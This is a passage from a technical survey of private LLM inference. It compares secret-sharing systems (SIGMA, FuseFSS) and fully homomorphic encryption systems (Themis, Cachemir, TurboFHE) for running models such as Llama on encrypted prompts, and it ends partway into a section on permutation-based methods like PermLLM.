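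The client could therefore encrypt a whole activation instead of a share. The host would multiply it by the weights and return the result without a mask. The client would then decrypt it, compute the non-linear step in the ordinary way and encrypt the outcome for the next multiplication. One layer of LLaMA-7B would take four exchanges:

| Client sends, encrypted | Host returns, encrypted | Client then computes |
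|---|---|---|
| Normalised activation, 4,096 numbers | Query, key and value, 12,288 numbers | Scores, softmax and weighted values |
| Attention result, 4,096 numbers | Projected result, 4,096 numbers | Addition and RMSNorm |
| Normalised activation, 4,096 numbers | Two feed-forward branches, 22,016 numbers | SiLU and the product of the branches |
| That product, 11,008 numbers | Narrowed vector, 4,096 numbers | Addition and the next RMSNorm |

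The client would store the KV cache unencrypted, which takes about 1 GB for 2,048 tokens at 16 bits per number. It would multiply queries and keys as plain numbers, avoiding CryptoGen's slow multiplications of encrypted ones. With 512 tokens of context, the query-key multiplications amount to only about 2% of the multiplications the host does. As in Petals, the client would also hold the embedding table and choose the next token.

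Softmax, SiLU and RMSNorm would be exact and take almost no time. Each ciphertext would go through only one matrix multiplication before the client replaced it, so the host would never need bootstrapping.

With 32 layers, each pass would take 128 round trips, however many hosts share the layers. Those trips would take 9 seconds per token if each lasts 70 milliseconds, or 0.5 seconds if each lasts 4 milliseconds. With CrypTen's method, two hosts would wait almost four minutes at 70 milliseconds per trip, or 13 seconds at 4 milliseconds.

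In the 2023 version of BumbleBee, each ciphertext for matrix multiplication is about 0.23 MB and holds 8,192 numbers. If every ciphertext were as full as possible, the client and the hosts would exchange 12 per layer, or 90 MB per token. BumbleBee's measured traffic for multiplications by weights was about 150 MB per token, so a real system would probably send more than 90 MB. Sending these amounts over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes 7 to 13 seconds per token.

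**Computation** would take by far the most time. BumbleBee's multiplications by weights took 316 seconds for eight tokens. If the time fell in proportion to the number of tokens, one token would take 40 seconds, but CryptoGen's results suggest that the time falls much less. CryptoGen's weight multiplications took 6.9 seconds per layer for one new token, while BOLT's took 4.8 seconds for 64 tokens. LLaMA-7B on a 64-processor host would therefore realistically take between 40 seconds and five minutes per token.

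Letting the client compute the non-linear steps would thus cut BumbleBee's traffic by about 80% and remove most of the client's work, but reduce the total time by a much smaller share. Faster hardware could change this. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which graphics cards sped up one of the main ciphertext operations by up to 100 times.

The closest step in these hybrids is in CryptoGen, where the client decrypts and re-encrypts cached values to deal with noise. The host masks the values first because its weights are secret. Marill also leaves non-linear steps to the client, but only in layers the client runs entirely by itself.

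This design would also make it easier to catch a cheating host. Before the conversation, the client could choose a secret random vector r for each matrix W and compute W·r. When a host returned Y as the product of X and W, the client would check whether Y·r equals X·(W·r), which takes far less work than computing X·W. A wrong result passes the check at most half the time, so with 20 random vectors it would pass every check less than one time in a million. The client would have to read all the weights once to prepare for these checks, but it wouldn't have to store the weights.

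In a mixture-of-experts model, the client would know which experts a token needs, but requesting only those experts' results from a host would reveal something about the token. To avoid this, the client would have to request the results of all the experts, which would greatly increase computation and traffic.

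## SIGMA and FuseFSS: faster non-linear steps from keys prepared in advance

With function secret sharing, the client doesn't have to take part in every layer. Two hosts run the model, as in CrypTen, but they compute the non-linear steps with keys that a dealer prepared before the prompt arrived. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) used this technique to run Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. In the literature that Das and colleagues collected up to July 2026, no system with conventional cryptographic protection had run a larger model. SIGMA assumes that the hosts are honest-but-curious and that neither colludes with the other or with the dealer.

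### Splitting a function into two keys

Suppose the hidden number is 7, numbers wrap around at 256, and the hosts need to compute, in shared form, whether it is negative. The dealer has already drawn a random mask, say 90, and given each host one share of it. Each host adds its share of the mask to its share of the 7, and they exchange the results. The two results add up to the masked value, 97, which reveals nothing about the hidden number to anyone who doesn't know the mask.

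The dealer never sees the 7, but it knows the mask, so it can work out which masked values stand for negative numbers. The numbers from 128 to 255 count as negative. After adding the mask of 90 and wrapping around, they become 218 to 255 and 0 to 89. The dealer can write a table of 256 lines in advance, with a 1 on those lines and a 0 on the others. It splits every entry into two shares and gives each host one of the two tables of shares.

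Both hosts then read line 97. One might find 143 and the other 113, which add up to 0 after wrapping around, so 7 is not negative. For −7, the masked value would be 83, and the two entries on line 83 would add up to 1. Neither host can work out the answer or the mask from its own table.

This comparison takes one round, in which the hosts exchange masked numbers. Each host then knows the full masked value, so it can compute the rest alone. CrypTen needs seven rounds because its hosts add their shares bit by bit.

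Such a table is impractical for real activations, because a 50-bit number would need about a quadrillion lines. Function secret sharing compresses it into a short key from which a host can compute any entry it needs. SIGMA's keys encode a table with a 1 on a single secret line. Each host starts with a random seed and follows the bits of the masked value down a binary tree, deriving a new seed at every level. The keys contain corrections that make the two hosts' seeds identical as soon as their path diverges from the path to the secret line, so their results cancel out. To perform a comparison, the hosts combine values along the path to compute shares of the answer to whether the masked value lies below or above the secret line.

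According to Gupta and colleagues' formula, the key for comparing a 50-bit number takes about 700 bytes, over 100 times the size of the number.

### GELU, softmax and layer norm from small tables

The hosts can use the same kind of key to look up a hidden number in a public table. They evaluate the key for every line, getting shares of 1 for the right line and shares of 0 for the rest. Each host multiplies these shares by the table's entries and adds up the results. The work grows with the length of the table, so Gupta and colleagues rewrote each non-linear step to need only short tables.

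**GELU** is almost the same as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The two differ by 0.159 at 1 and −1, and by practically zero beyond 4 and −4. The hosts compute ReLU with a comparison, look up the difference in a 256-entry table and subtract it, which takes five rounds. SiLU works the same way, but its difference from ReLU extends to 16 and −16, so its table has 1,024 entries.

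**Softmax** starts with a search for the largest score. Each level of comparisons takes two rounds instead of CrypTen's eight, so 512 scores take 18 rounds instead of 72. After subtracting the maximum, the hosts need exponentials only for inputs between −16 and 0, because the exponential of anything lower rounds to zero. They split each exponential into two factors, for example e^(−2.51) = e^(−2.5) · e^(−0.01), and look up each factor in a table of 256 entries, whereas a single table would need 65,536. The sum of the exponentials always lies between 1 and the number of scores, so the hosts can look up its reciprocal in another fairly small table.

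**Layer norm** and RMSNorm are harder because the input to the inverse square root has no useful upper limit. The hosts first compute, as secret shares, which two powers of two the number lies between. They then scale it and keep only its leading digits, as in scientific notation. The result fits into 13 bits, so a table of 8,192 entries covers every case. This takes about six rounds, compared with 33 for CrypTen's 11 Newton updates.

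SIGMA also replaces CrypTen's insecure local truncation with a secure version based on comparisons. This adds work, but SIGMA still needs far fewer rounds than CrypTen. Huang and colleagues estimated times for BERT-base on two networks that differ only in round-trip time. The differences between the two networks' estimates imply about 38 round trips per layer for SIGMA and 210 for CrypTen.

None of this requires retraining the model. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Llama-2-7B scored 69.9% under SIGMA and 70.2% without protection.

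### 23 seconds online, after 255 GB of keys

Gupta and colleagues used two machines, each with one A6000 graphics card and 1 TB of memory, connected by a 9.4 Gbit/s link with a 0.05-millisecond round-trip time. The times below are for a single pass over 128 tokens. The online times leave out key preparation, which the last three rows show separately.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Online time, fast local network | 23 s | 38 s |
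| Online time, 305 Mbit/s and 60 ms | 5.7 min | 8.3 min |
| Data sent online | 12 GB | 19 GB |
| Keys for each host | 255 GB | 419 GB |
| Time to generate the keys | 20 s | 41 s |
| Time to deliver them at 9.4 Gbit/s | 217 s | 357 s |

Gupta and colleagues report that an unprotected pass of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 0.37 seconds. The protected pass takes 4.3 minutes even on the fast network, including key generation and delivery.

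The keys take up so much space because every hidden number needs its own key. A 128-token pass of Llama-2-7B involves 45 million SiLU computations, and SIGMA's CPU version needs about 1.5 KB of keys for each, so the SiLU keys alone take up more than 60 GB. The GPU version uses one key for all three comparisons in each GELU or SiLU, because they test the same masked value against different limits. This nearly halves the size of the keys for GELU but requires more computation.

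The size of the keys affects latency even after delivery, because the keys must be copied from the machine's main memory to the graphics card. In a test of a million GELUs, this copying took 34 of the 70 milliseconds, communication took 20, and computation took 16.

On the models that both could run on these machines, SIGMA's online phase was still 12 to 19 times as fast as CrypTen's. SIGMA's total time, including preparation, was also shorter than CrypTen's online time alone. The total-time result depends on the 9.4 Gbit/s link, because nearly all the preparation time is spent delivering the keys.

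### What FuseFSS combines

SIGMA has a separate hand-written protocol for each non-linear step, with its own comparisons, corrections and keys. *FuseFSS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces these protocols with a compiler that uses the same form for every step. A developer describes a function as a list of intervals with a simple polynomial for each. The compiler turns this description into at most two key evaluations on the masked value. One evaluation does all the comparisons, and the other looks up the coefficients of the right polynomial.

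ReLU, the simplest example, equals 1·x + 0 for positive numbers and 0·x + 0 for negative ones. The lookup gives the hosts shares of the right pair of coefficients without revealing which pair it is, and they then compute the result with one multiplication.

The compiler also has to prevent a key's size from revealing information about the mask. In the example above, the mask of 90 split the negative numbers into two intervals, 218 to 255 and 0 to 89. A different mask might have left them in one interval, which would need a shorter key. FuseFSS therefore pads all keys for the same function to the same size. In a test of one GELU operation, padding raised the time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

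The next table compares the two systems on the same machines, with one newer graphics card per host. The model is BERT-large with an input of 128 tokens.

| | SIGMA | FuseFSS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online time | 4.03 s | 3.00 s | 25.7% |
| Data sent online | 2.83 GB | 2.38 GB | 16% |
| Time to generate the keys | 3.21 s | 2.48 s | 23% |
| Key size | 48.8 GB | 37.1 GB | 24% |

The gain is smaller for larger models with short inputs. On LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, FuseFSS was 18% faster and its keys were 8% smaller. With 16 tokens, it was 8% faster and its keys were 4% smaller. Decoding processes only one token at a time, so it would probably benefit even less. A linear extrapolation from the measured times suggests that either system would take about 4.5 seconds to process a single token on this hardware. Much of that time may be spent hiding the weights, which is unnecessary for a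 public model.

Distance also reduces FuseFSS's advantage over SIGMA. *FuseFSS* projects that, on a network with a 4-millisecond round trip and 400 MB/s, BERT-large takes 26.6 seconds with SIGMA and 23.4 with FuseFSS, a reduction of 12%. These projections imply that both systems need about 2,200 rounds, or just over 90 per layer, so FuseFSS saves computation and data but almost no rounds. The per-layer count is more than twice the 38 implied by Huang and colleagues' estimates, perhaps because the two groups count messages sent together differently.

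With FuseFSS, finding the largest score is now the slowest part of softmax, taking 77 of the 160 milliseconds on BERT-base. The compiler can't simplify this step because it compares scores with each other instead of applying a function to each one.

### Hosts on ordinary connections

A host with a 100 Mbit/s connection would need 5.7 hours to download its 255 GB of keys for one 128-token pass of Llama-2-7B. The 12 GB of online traffic would take at least another eight minutes.

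Public weights would make the keys somewhat smaller. *FuseFSS* gives SIGMA's key sizes for LLaMA-7B as 71.6, 95.7 and 146.1 GB for 16, 32 and 64 tokens. These figures and Gupta and colleagues' 255 GB for 128 tokens fit a fixed amount of about 48 GB plus roughly 1.5 GB per token, rising slightly for longer texts. The fixed part is about the size of one random mask per weight, so it would probably disappear if the weights were public. The 1.5 GB per token would remain because it comes mainly from the non-linear steps and truncations.

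Each token of the answer would need about as much key material as a token of the prompt. A host that downloaded keys for eight hours every night would receive 360 GB, enough for about 240 tokens of prompt and answer combined. If four pairs of hosts each ran a quarter of the layers, each host would need a quarter of the keys, and the same download would last for about 960 tokens, which might be enough for one short conversation a day.

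Like Beaver triples, the keys work only once, so even a repeated question needs a new set. Delivering them in advance helps only until the supply runs out. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, which used a small image-recognition model on a 70 MB/s network, throughput fell from about 6 queries per second to 0.4 once the prepared keys ran out, and some jobs waited more than 300 seconds. Storage can also be a bottleneck. Reading the keys for BERT-base from a 1 GB/s disk instead of memory made the online phase 47% longer.

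### Who can be the dealer

The dealer knows every mask, so it needs only one host's masked values to recover the hidden numbers. In the example, a dealer that knows the 90 and learns the 97 can calculate the 7. The two hosts could also recover it without the dealer by combining their shares. Any two of the three parties can therefore read the prompt, just as any two hosts can in PUMA.

If volunteers acted as dealers, one operator would be as likely to control two of the three parties as in PUMA. A company could act as the dealer instead. It would never receive masked values unless a host passed them on, so it would be easier to trust than a company that runs the model. However, it would have to send the two hosts a total of about 3 GB for every token, and someone would have to pay for that traffic.

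The hosts could also generate the keys together, using another MPC protocol. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but tested only keys generated by a dealer. In Cheng and colleagues' Mosformer, a third host is the dealer, so it has the same weakness.

The client is the obvious candidate to generate the masks and keys, because it already knows the prompt and has no reason to collude against itself. The prompt would then be safe as long as the two hosts in each group didn't collude. With public weights, the client wouldn't have to do the model's large matrix multiplications, since each host can multiply its own shares by the weights. It would only have to generate the masks and keys, which took 20 seconds for Llama-2-7B on a graphics card, including the work for secret weights. It could then go offline while the hosts processed the prompt.

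But the client would have to upload the keys. At 20 Mbit/s, 3 GB takes 20 minutes, so a client uploading nonstop could supply keys for only about 70 tokens a day. A large part of each key is the same for both hosts, so the client could send that part to one host to forward to the other, but this would at best halve the upload. Even at 1 Gbit/s, the client would need 12 to 24 seconds to upload the keys for each token.

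The client would be better off downloading the model. LLaMA-7B takes 13 GB, less than a tenth the size of the keys that the two hosts need for one 128-token prompt. A client without enough memory for the whole model could keep it on disk and load one layer at a time. This would be slow, but much faster than uploading keys over a home connection, and no host would receive any part of the prompt.

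## Themis and Cachemir: one host computing on ciphertext alone

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the client also has to upload gigabytes of keys, but only once, because the same keys work for every prompt. A single host can then run whole layers on encrypted data without help from the client or a second host. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this way. Their open-source system, Themis, took about six minutes to process 128 tokens on one graphics card.

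### Through the chain and back

As in Petals, the client looks up its token's vector of 4,096 numbers in the public embedding table. It encrypts the vector with its secret key and sends the ciphertext to the first host. That host multiplies the ciphertext by its public weights, computes polynomials in place of the non-linear steps, adds the new key and value to its encrypted KV cache, and sends the encrypted result to the next host. The last host returns a ciphertext that only the client can decrypt.

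The hosts gain nothing by colluding, because even an operator who ran all of them would have only ciphertexts, public weights and keys that can't decrypt anything. The prompt is safe as long as nobody finds an efficient way to solve a variant of learning with errors, the problem that also protects BumbleBee's ciphertexts.

The client can choose the next token itself. It decrypts the last activation and multiplies it by the public output matrix, which takes about 1 GB of memory for Llama-3-8B. A client with little memory can leave this multiplication to the last host, which returns the 128,256 scores in four ciphertexts.

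A host can also choose the token without decrypting anything. In *MOAI* (2026), finding the highest score took 2.5 seconds per input in a batch. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) adapts random sampling to encrypted scores and orders the vocabulary so that small errors do less harm. If a host chose the tokens, the client could go offline while the hosts wrote the answer. But this would save almost no time, because a round trip to the client takes a fraction of a second and computing the layers takes far longer.

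The messages between hosts are small compared with those in the other protocols. At its smallest, a ciphertext is about 1 MB and holds the activations for eight tokens. A 128-token prompt therefore needs 16 ciphertexts, or 17 MB, which a 100 Mbit/s connection can send in 1.3 seconds.

The hosts also need evaluation keys. When a host multiplies two ciphertexts or rearranges the numbers inside one, the client's secret key can no longer decrypt the result. An evaluation key converts the result, without decrypting it, back into a form that the secret key can decrypt. The client must supply one key for multiplications and one for every distance by which the hosts shift numbers. Every host runs complete layers, so each needs the full set.

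One test in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used settings under which a single key takes up about 115 MB. Forty such keys would take up 4.6 GB and need about half an hour to upload at 20 Mbit/s. The client would only have to upload them to one host, which could forward them to the others.

Themis assumes that the host is honest-but-curious. A malicious host couldn't read the activation, but could substitute one computed from text it chose, because anyone can make a ciphertext that the client's key will decrypt. The client would then receive an answer to the wrong prompt and couldn't detect the swap from the ciphertext.

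### Slots, rotations and levels

All the systems in this section use the CKKS encryption scheme, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. In Themis, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, each holding one number. Adding or multiplying two ciphertexts adds or multiplies the numbers in every slot at once, so CKKS is efficient when the slots are full.

A host can't take a single number out of a ciphertext. To combine numbers in different slots, it rotates the ciphertext, which moves every number by the same distance and wraps those at the end around to the start. For example, to add up (1, 2, 3, 4), the host rotates it by two places and adds the result to the original, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates this by one place and adds the result to (4, 6, 4, 6), which gives (10, 10, 10, 10). Adding up 4,096 numbers this way takes 12 rotations.

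Multiplication by a weight matrix also uses rotations. For example, to multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the encrypted vector (5, 6), the host first multiplies the vector by the matrix's main diagonal, (1, 4), which gives (5, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), which gives (12, 15). The sum, (17, 39), is the correct product.

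Each multiplication reduces how many more the host can perform on a ciphertext. As in secret sharing, the host works with fractions scaled up to whole numbers and has to divide by the scale after every multiplication. In CKKS, this division also shrinks the modulus, the limit at which the encrypted numbers wrap around. The number of successive multiplications remaining is the ciphertext's level. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times uses three levels.

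### Bootstrapping

At level zero, the host has to bootstrap the ciphertext before it can multiply again. It first treats the ciphertext as if it had a much larger modulus. Decrypting the result would give the right number plus an unknown multiple of the old modulus. To remove this multiple, the host applies a sine wave whose period is the old modulus. A sine wave is almost a straight line near zero, so small numbers come out nearly unchanged. The host can't compute a sine directly either, so it approximates the sine with a polynomial.

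The encryption settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) allot 15 levels to bootstrapping and leave 13 for the model's own computation. A model needs thousands of bootstrappings, and You and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds for one on an H100 graphics card and 34 on an RTX 4090, a consumer card.

The sine wave works only for small numbers, so every CKKS slot should hold a value between −1 and 1. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) divide each number by a bound measured in advance, bootstrap, and then multiply by the same bound. With a bound of 8, this loses three bits of precision.

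### Replacing functions with polynomials

Secret-sharing systems can compare a hidden number with several limits and use a different formula for each range. Comparisons are very slow in CKKS, so Themis uses a single polynomial for the whole range of inputs. The designer has to choose an acceptable error and an interval that contains the inputs, then find the lowest-degree polynomial that stays within that error on the interval.

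A simple example is the exponential between −1 and 1. The usual power series, cut off after the square, is 1 + x + 0.5x². It is exact at 0 but off by 0.22 at 1. A better choice is the quadratic that matches the exponential at −0.87, 0 and 0.87:

eˣ ≈ 1 + 1.130x + 0.532x²

The polynomial's error stays below 0.06 over the whole interval. These three points are Chebyshev nodes, which lie closer together near the ends of an interval. *ENSI* (He, Wang et al., 2025) uses the same method with higher degrees. Themis uses the Remez algorithm, which adjusts the polynomial until its largest error is as small as possible.

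The degree depends heavily on the width of the interval. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound for a degree d that is high enough:

d ≥ h · (C/τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the width of the interval, τ is the largest acceptable error, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, an interval twice as wide needs up to twice the degree. Doubling the degree uses one more level and, with an efficient order of operations, about 40% more multiplications between ciphertexts. The extra level can matter more, because it may force the host to bootstrap sooner.

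Fan and colleagues added random errors to the non-linear steps of an unencrypted model to test how much error it tolerates. They found that SiLU could be off by as much as 0.02, about 80 times the limit in earlier work. Accepting this larger error reduced the average polynomial degree from 64 to 23.

### Softmax and RMSNorm

For softmax, the hosts can't search for the largest score, so Themis subtracts a constant that is at least as large as any score seen in tests. The remaining inputs still cover too wide a range for one polynomial. The host therefore divides them by 2ᵏ, computes the exponentials on this much narrower interval, and repeats the following step k times:

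uᵢ ← uᵢ² / Σⱼ uⱼ²

Each repetition has the same effect as doubling the scores. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, subtracting 2 and halving gives 0, −1 and −2. The exponentials of these are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and their squares add up to 1.154. Dividing each square by this sum gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which are the correct softmax weights.

Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two repetitions, but the first two layers need four and the last needs five. Dividing after every squaring keeps the numbers within known limits. After the first repetition, the sum of squares for 128 scores is always between 1/128 and 1, so the designer knows which interval the next polynomial has to cover.

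The host divides by multiplying each u by the inverse square root of the sum and squaring the result. The inverse square root needs a high-degree polynomial, but there is only one sum for each row of scores. For a 128-token prompt, one layer has 524,288 scores, which fill 16 ciphertexts, but only 4,096 sums, which fit in one. Themis evaluates the polynomial and bootstraps on that single ciphertext.

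RMSNorm has the same advantage, because each token needs only one inverse square root. As in SOAL, Park and colleagues first multiply the input to the inverse square root by a constant for each layer, which brings it to between 0.18 and 5.5. In Themis, the polynomials for RMSNorm have an average degree of about 230, ten times that for SiLU, but computing them takes only about 0.01 seconds per layer.

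He and colleagues also bootstrap at this narrow point. Their system, ENSI, stores each coordinate of the activation in a separate ciphertext. Adding up the squared coordinates reduces thousands of ciphertexts to one, and ENSI bootstraps that one instead of all the others.

### Making extreme values smaller

The polynomial has to cover the largest input that might occur, and the host computes it for every slot, so one extreme value slows the computation for all the others. Park and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, inputs to Llama-2-7B's RMSNorm were as large as 2,244.

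The largest values come from the first appearance of certain tokens. Park and colleagues deal with them as SOAL does, by putting a fixed prefix of such tokens before every prompt. This reduced the largest input to RMSNorm from 2,244 to 7.65 and the largest input to SiLU from 23 to 10.8. The largest softmax input fell only from 39 to 33.

Other extreme values always occur in the same few coordinates of the activation. To spread them out, Park and colleagues multiply the activation by an orthogonal matrix, which turns a vector without changing its length. For example, such a matrix can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). If R is this matrix and W the next weight matrix, the hosts replace W with RᵀW, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R. The result stays the same because

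(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

The hosts can change the public weights in advance, so most of this adds no work to the encrypted computation. The table shows the largest output of the last matrix in the feed-forward part of Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Largest output |
|---|---|
| Original model | 310.6 |
| Fixed prefix | 12.1 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 14.9 |
| Both | 1.9 |

Neither method requires retraining, and both leave the model's computation almost unchanged. The prefix adds a few tokens to the model's input.

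### When an input falls outside the interval

A polynomial approximation can be very inaccurate just outside its interval. A polynomial of degree 23 that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 can reach about 820,000 at 1.2. Later steps multiply the error, and an error in a single slot can ruin the answer. The host can't detect the error because the value is encrypted.

Fan and colleagues therefore measured the inputs on sample texts and set the limits at 1.2 times the largest. They also compared Wikipedia articles with general web pages and found that the typical size of large inputs was the same in both, though some layers differed. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that every prompt stays within the limits. A prompt in an unusual language, a long table of numbers or a text written to cause trouble may exceed them.

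Bootstrapping tolerates numbers above its bound better than the polynomials do. According to Park and colleagues, a number slightly above the bound only loses some precision, and a number twice the bound loses two more bits. They therefore use generous limits for the polynomials and tighter ones for bootstrapping.

Themis's polynomial approximations raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity on ordinary text slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79, though Fan and colleagues tested only eight passages of 128 tokens. They ran this test without encryption, and their table still has a placeholder for the encrypted model's perplexity. In a separate test, three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token.

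Yu, Soto and colleagues report that their approximations did not change perplexity, which stayed at 8.83 on a larger test. In an encrypted run by You and colleagues, the last activations had a relative error of 0.035% after decryption. These results make it likely that encrypted models work about as well as ordinary ones on typical prompts, but they don't show how often encrypted models fail on unusual prompts.

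### Themis: six minutes to read a prompt

Themis took 366.4 seconds to run all 32 layers on an encrypted 128-token prompt, using one H100 card and 58.9 GiB of its memory. For comparison, Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, an earlier system for the much smaller BERT-base, to Llama-3-8B. The adapted version took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware.

Most of the gain comes from preparing the weights more efficiently. Before a host can multiply a ciphertext by weights, it has to encode them, which means arranging them in slots and turning them into a polynomial. The arrangement depends on where the activation's numbers sit in the ciphertext. The adapted THOR needed 425,984 of these polynomials per layer and spent more time making them than multiplying by them. Themis arranges the activations so that one encoded piece of the weights works for several ciphertexts. In a test of one layer, this reduced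 the time for preparing weights from 30.3 seconds to 1.1 seconds.

The next table shows where the time went in a typical layer.

| Step | THOR-style version | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part, including SiLU | 27.2 s | 4.3 s |
| Attention scores, softmax and weighted values | 11.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Queries, keys and values | 5.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Attention output matrix | 5.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Bootstrapping | 5.1 s | 2.3 s |
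| Everything else | 5.7 s | 1.8 s |
| Total | 60.9 s | 11.1 s |

Softmax alone took two thirds of the time in CrypTen. In Themis, the polynomials for softmax, SiLU and RMSNorm take less than 0.3 seconds per layer, but they use up levels and so cause much of the bootstrapping.

Themis's layers would be easy to divide among hosts because each layer receives and returns ciphertexts in the same format, and the system already bootstraps between layers. Four hosts could run eight layers each, passing the ciphertexts to the next host just before bootstrapping, when they are smallest. Nobody has measured such a chain, but the transfers would add only a few seconds to the six minutes.

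Later software is much faster on the same task. TurboFHE, a compiler by You et al., divides the work among several graphics cards. You et al. used it to rebuild Sylph, a later version of the system by Park et al. Park et al. report that Cerium, another multi-card system, needed eight H100s to reach 295 seconds. All the times below are for 128 encrypted tokens on Llama-3-8B.

| System | Graphics cards | Time |
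|---|---|---|
| Themis | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| Cerium | 8 H100 | 295 s |
| TurboFHE | 1 RTX 4090 | 133 s |
| TurboFHE | 1 H100 | 95 s |
| TurboFHE | 8 H100 | 25 s |
| Sylph | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 20 s |

The RTX 4090 result matters most to volunteers because it shows that a consumer card can process an encrypted prompt in just over two minutes. The results for eight cards don't apply to eight volunteers. When You and colleagues linked RTX 4090s at about 16 GB/s, dividing a single bootstrapping among them saved no time. A 100 Mbit/s connection is over 1,000 times slower, so distant hosts can't speed up a layer by sharing it, though they can take turns running layers.

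### Cachemir: a minute and a half per generated token

During decoding, a single token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. Cachemir (Yu, Soto and colleagues) fills the whole ciphertext with eight copies of the activation and multiplies each copy by a different part of the weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this reduces the number of multiplications from 4,096 to 512 and the number of rotations from 375 to 52.

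Cachemir also keeps an encrypted KV cache and can add new tokens to it with little computation. It places the keys of several tokens in alternating slots of one ciphertext, which matches the arrangement of the query. It spreads each value vector over many ciphertexts so that the attention result is already arranged correctly for the next matrix. The cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 GB, over 100 times the size of an unencrypted one.

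Cachemir chooses where to bootstrap by building a graph of the possible levels at each step and finding the fastest path through a layer. It reuses this plan in every layer.

With a context of 512 tokens, one layer of Llama-3-8B takes 3.02 seconds on an A100 GPU, including 1.78 seconds for bootstrapping. All 32 layers take 97 seconds. Yu, Soto and colleagues calculated these figures by adding the times of separate steps, so a complete run might take longer. The encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, more than any single GPU holds. Dividing the layers among hosts would help, because each host would store only its own part.

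Park and colleagues estimate 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 cards, based on measuring one layer and multiplying by 32. Their system reads up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128 of the prompt, which it processes in 85 seconds. This suits someone who asks a private question about a public document. The hosts see the document, and its keys and values stay unencrypted, so the attention steps take less computation. Generating a token would take longer if all 4,096 tokens were encrypted.

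A 200-token answer would take almost two hours at 33 seconds per token, and more than five hours at Cachemir's speed. Unprotected collaborative inference would take 40 seconds. Das and colleagues cite an estimate that CKKS inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference on comparable hardware.

### Times that hold only for batches

Park and colleagues quote 51.84 seconds per token for NEXUS, one of the first FHE systems for language models, running Llama-3-8B with eight input tokens on four A100 cards. This time is amortised, meaning the time for a whole batch is divided by the number of inputs in it. NEXUS therefore seems faster than Cachemir, but each user has to wait for the whole batch, which would take almost 28 minutes with 32 inputs.

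Batches help NEXUS because it has to expand compressed data before multiplying by a weight matrix. The expansion takes the same time for one input as for many, so the expansion time per input is small only in a large batch. A single user generating one token at a time can't fill a batch, because each token depends on the one before it.

MOAI's times are amortised too. Each ciphertext holds numbers from many inputs, which avoids most rotations. Even so, the three large feed-forward matrices took 18 seconds per layer for a single token of Llama-3-8B, or almost ten minutes for 32 layers. If collaborative inference combined users' inputs in one ciphertext, whoever held the key could decrypt all of them.

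### Lookup tables, simpler models and special chips

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS with TFHE, an encryption scheme that suits some steps better. TFHE encrypts single numbers and can look them up in a table while removing noise. In softmax, CKKS computes the many exponentials together, and TFHE computes the single reciprocal, which would need many multiplications in a row under CKKS. An ordinary TFHE table has only about 2,000 entries, too few for the reciprocal's wide range, so ROSETTA uses several tables, with more entries where the function changes quickly.

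ROSETTA generated tokens 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir, and perplexity rose by 1.4% on average. If the same speedup applied to Cachemir's 97 seconds per token on Llama-3-8B, ROSETTA would take 46 to 65 seconds per token on one card.

ENSI gains speed by running BitNet, a simpler model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the host only has to add and subtract ciphertexts. Multiplying by a weight matrix was 5.8 to 8 times as fast as in NEXUS. ENSI also replaces softmax with a sigmoid, which treats each score separately and needs no sum or division. He and colleagues say this replacement requires no retraining, but the attention weights don't add up to one, so a model trained with softmax may behave differently. Neither change helps someone who wants to use a particular open model such as Llama.

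Specialized chips could eventually make a larger difference. You et al. cite several designs that speed up the basic operations of FHE, including bootstrapping. But all the measured results they cite for complete models, such as BERT and Llama, come from graphics cards.

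## PermLLM, Cascade and secure hardware: more speed for a weaker or different guarantee

Fully homomorphic encryption protects the prompt even if all the hosts collude, but generating one token takes at least half a minute. Several groups have tried to get closer to normal speed by accepting a weaker guarantee. PermLLM, STIP and Centaur reveal the real activations to one party in shuffled order, and Cascade gives each host only some of the tokens. Secure hardware offers a different kind of guarantee, which depends on the chip being secure.

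### Computing on shuffled numbers

GELU treats every number separately, so a machine can apply it to a shuffled list and restore the order afterwards. Softmax also works on a shuffled list. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the scores arrive as −2, 2 and 0, the weights are 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12, shuffled in the same way as the scores. Normalisation works too, because the mean and variance of a list don't depend on its order.

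Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, used this to avoid the slow approximations in systems such as PUMA. A company with secret weights and its user hold secret shares of every activation, x₀ and x₁. The company chooses a random order π for each non-linear step. In advance, a helper gives the user two random vectors, r and s, and gives the company π(r) − s. The user then sends x₁ − r to the company, which computes

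π(x₀) + π(x₁ − r) + π(r) − s = π(x) − s

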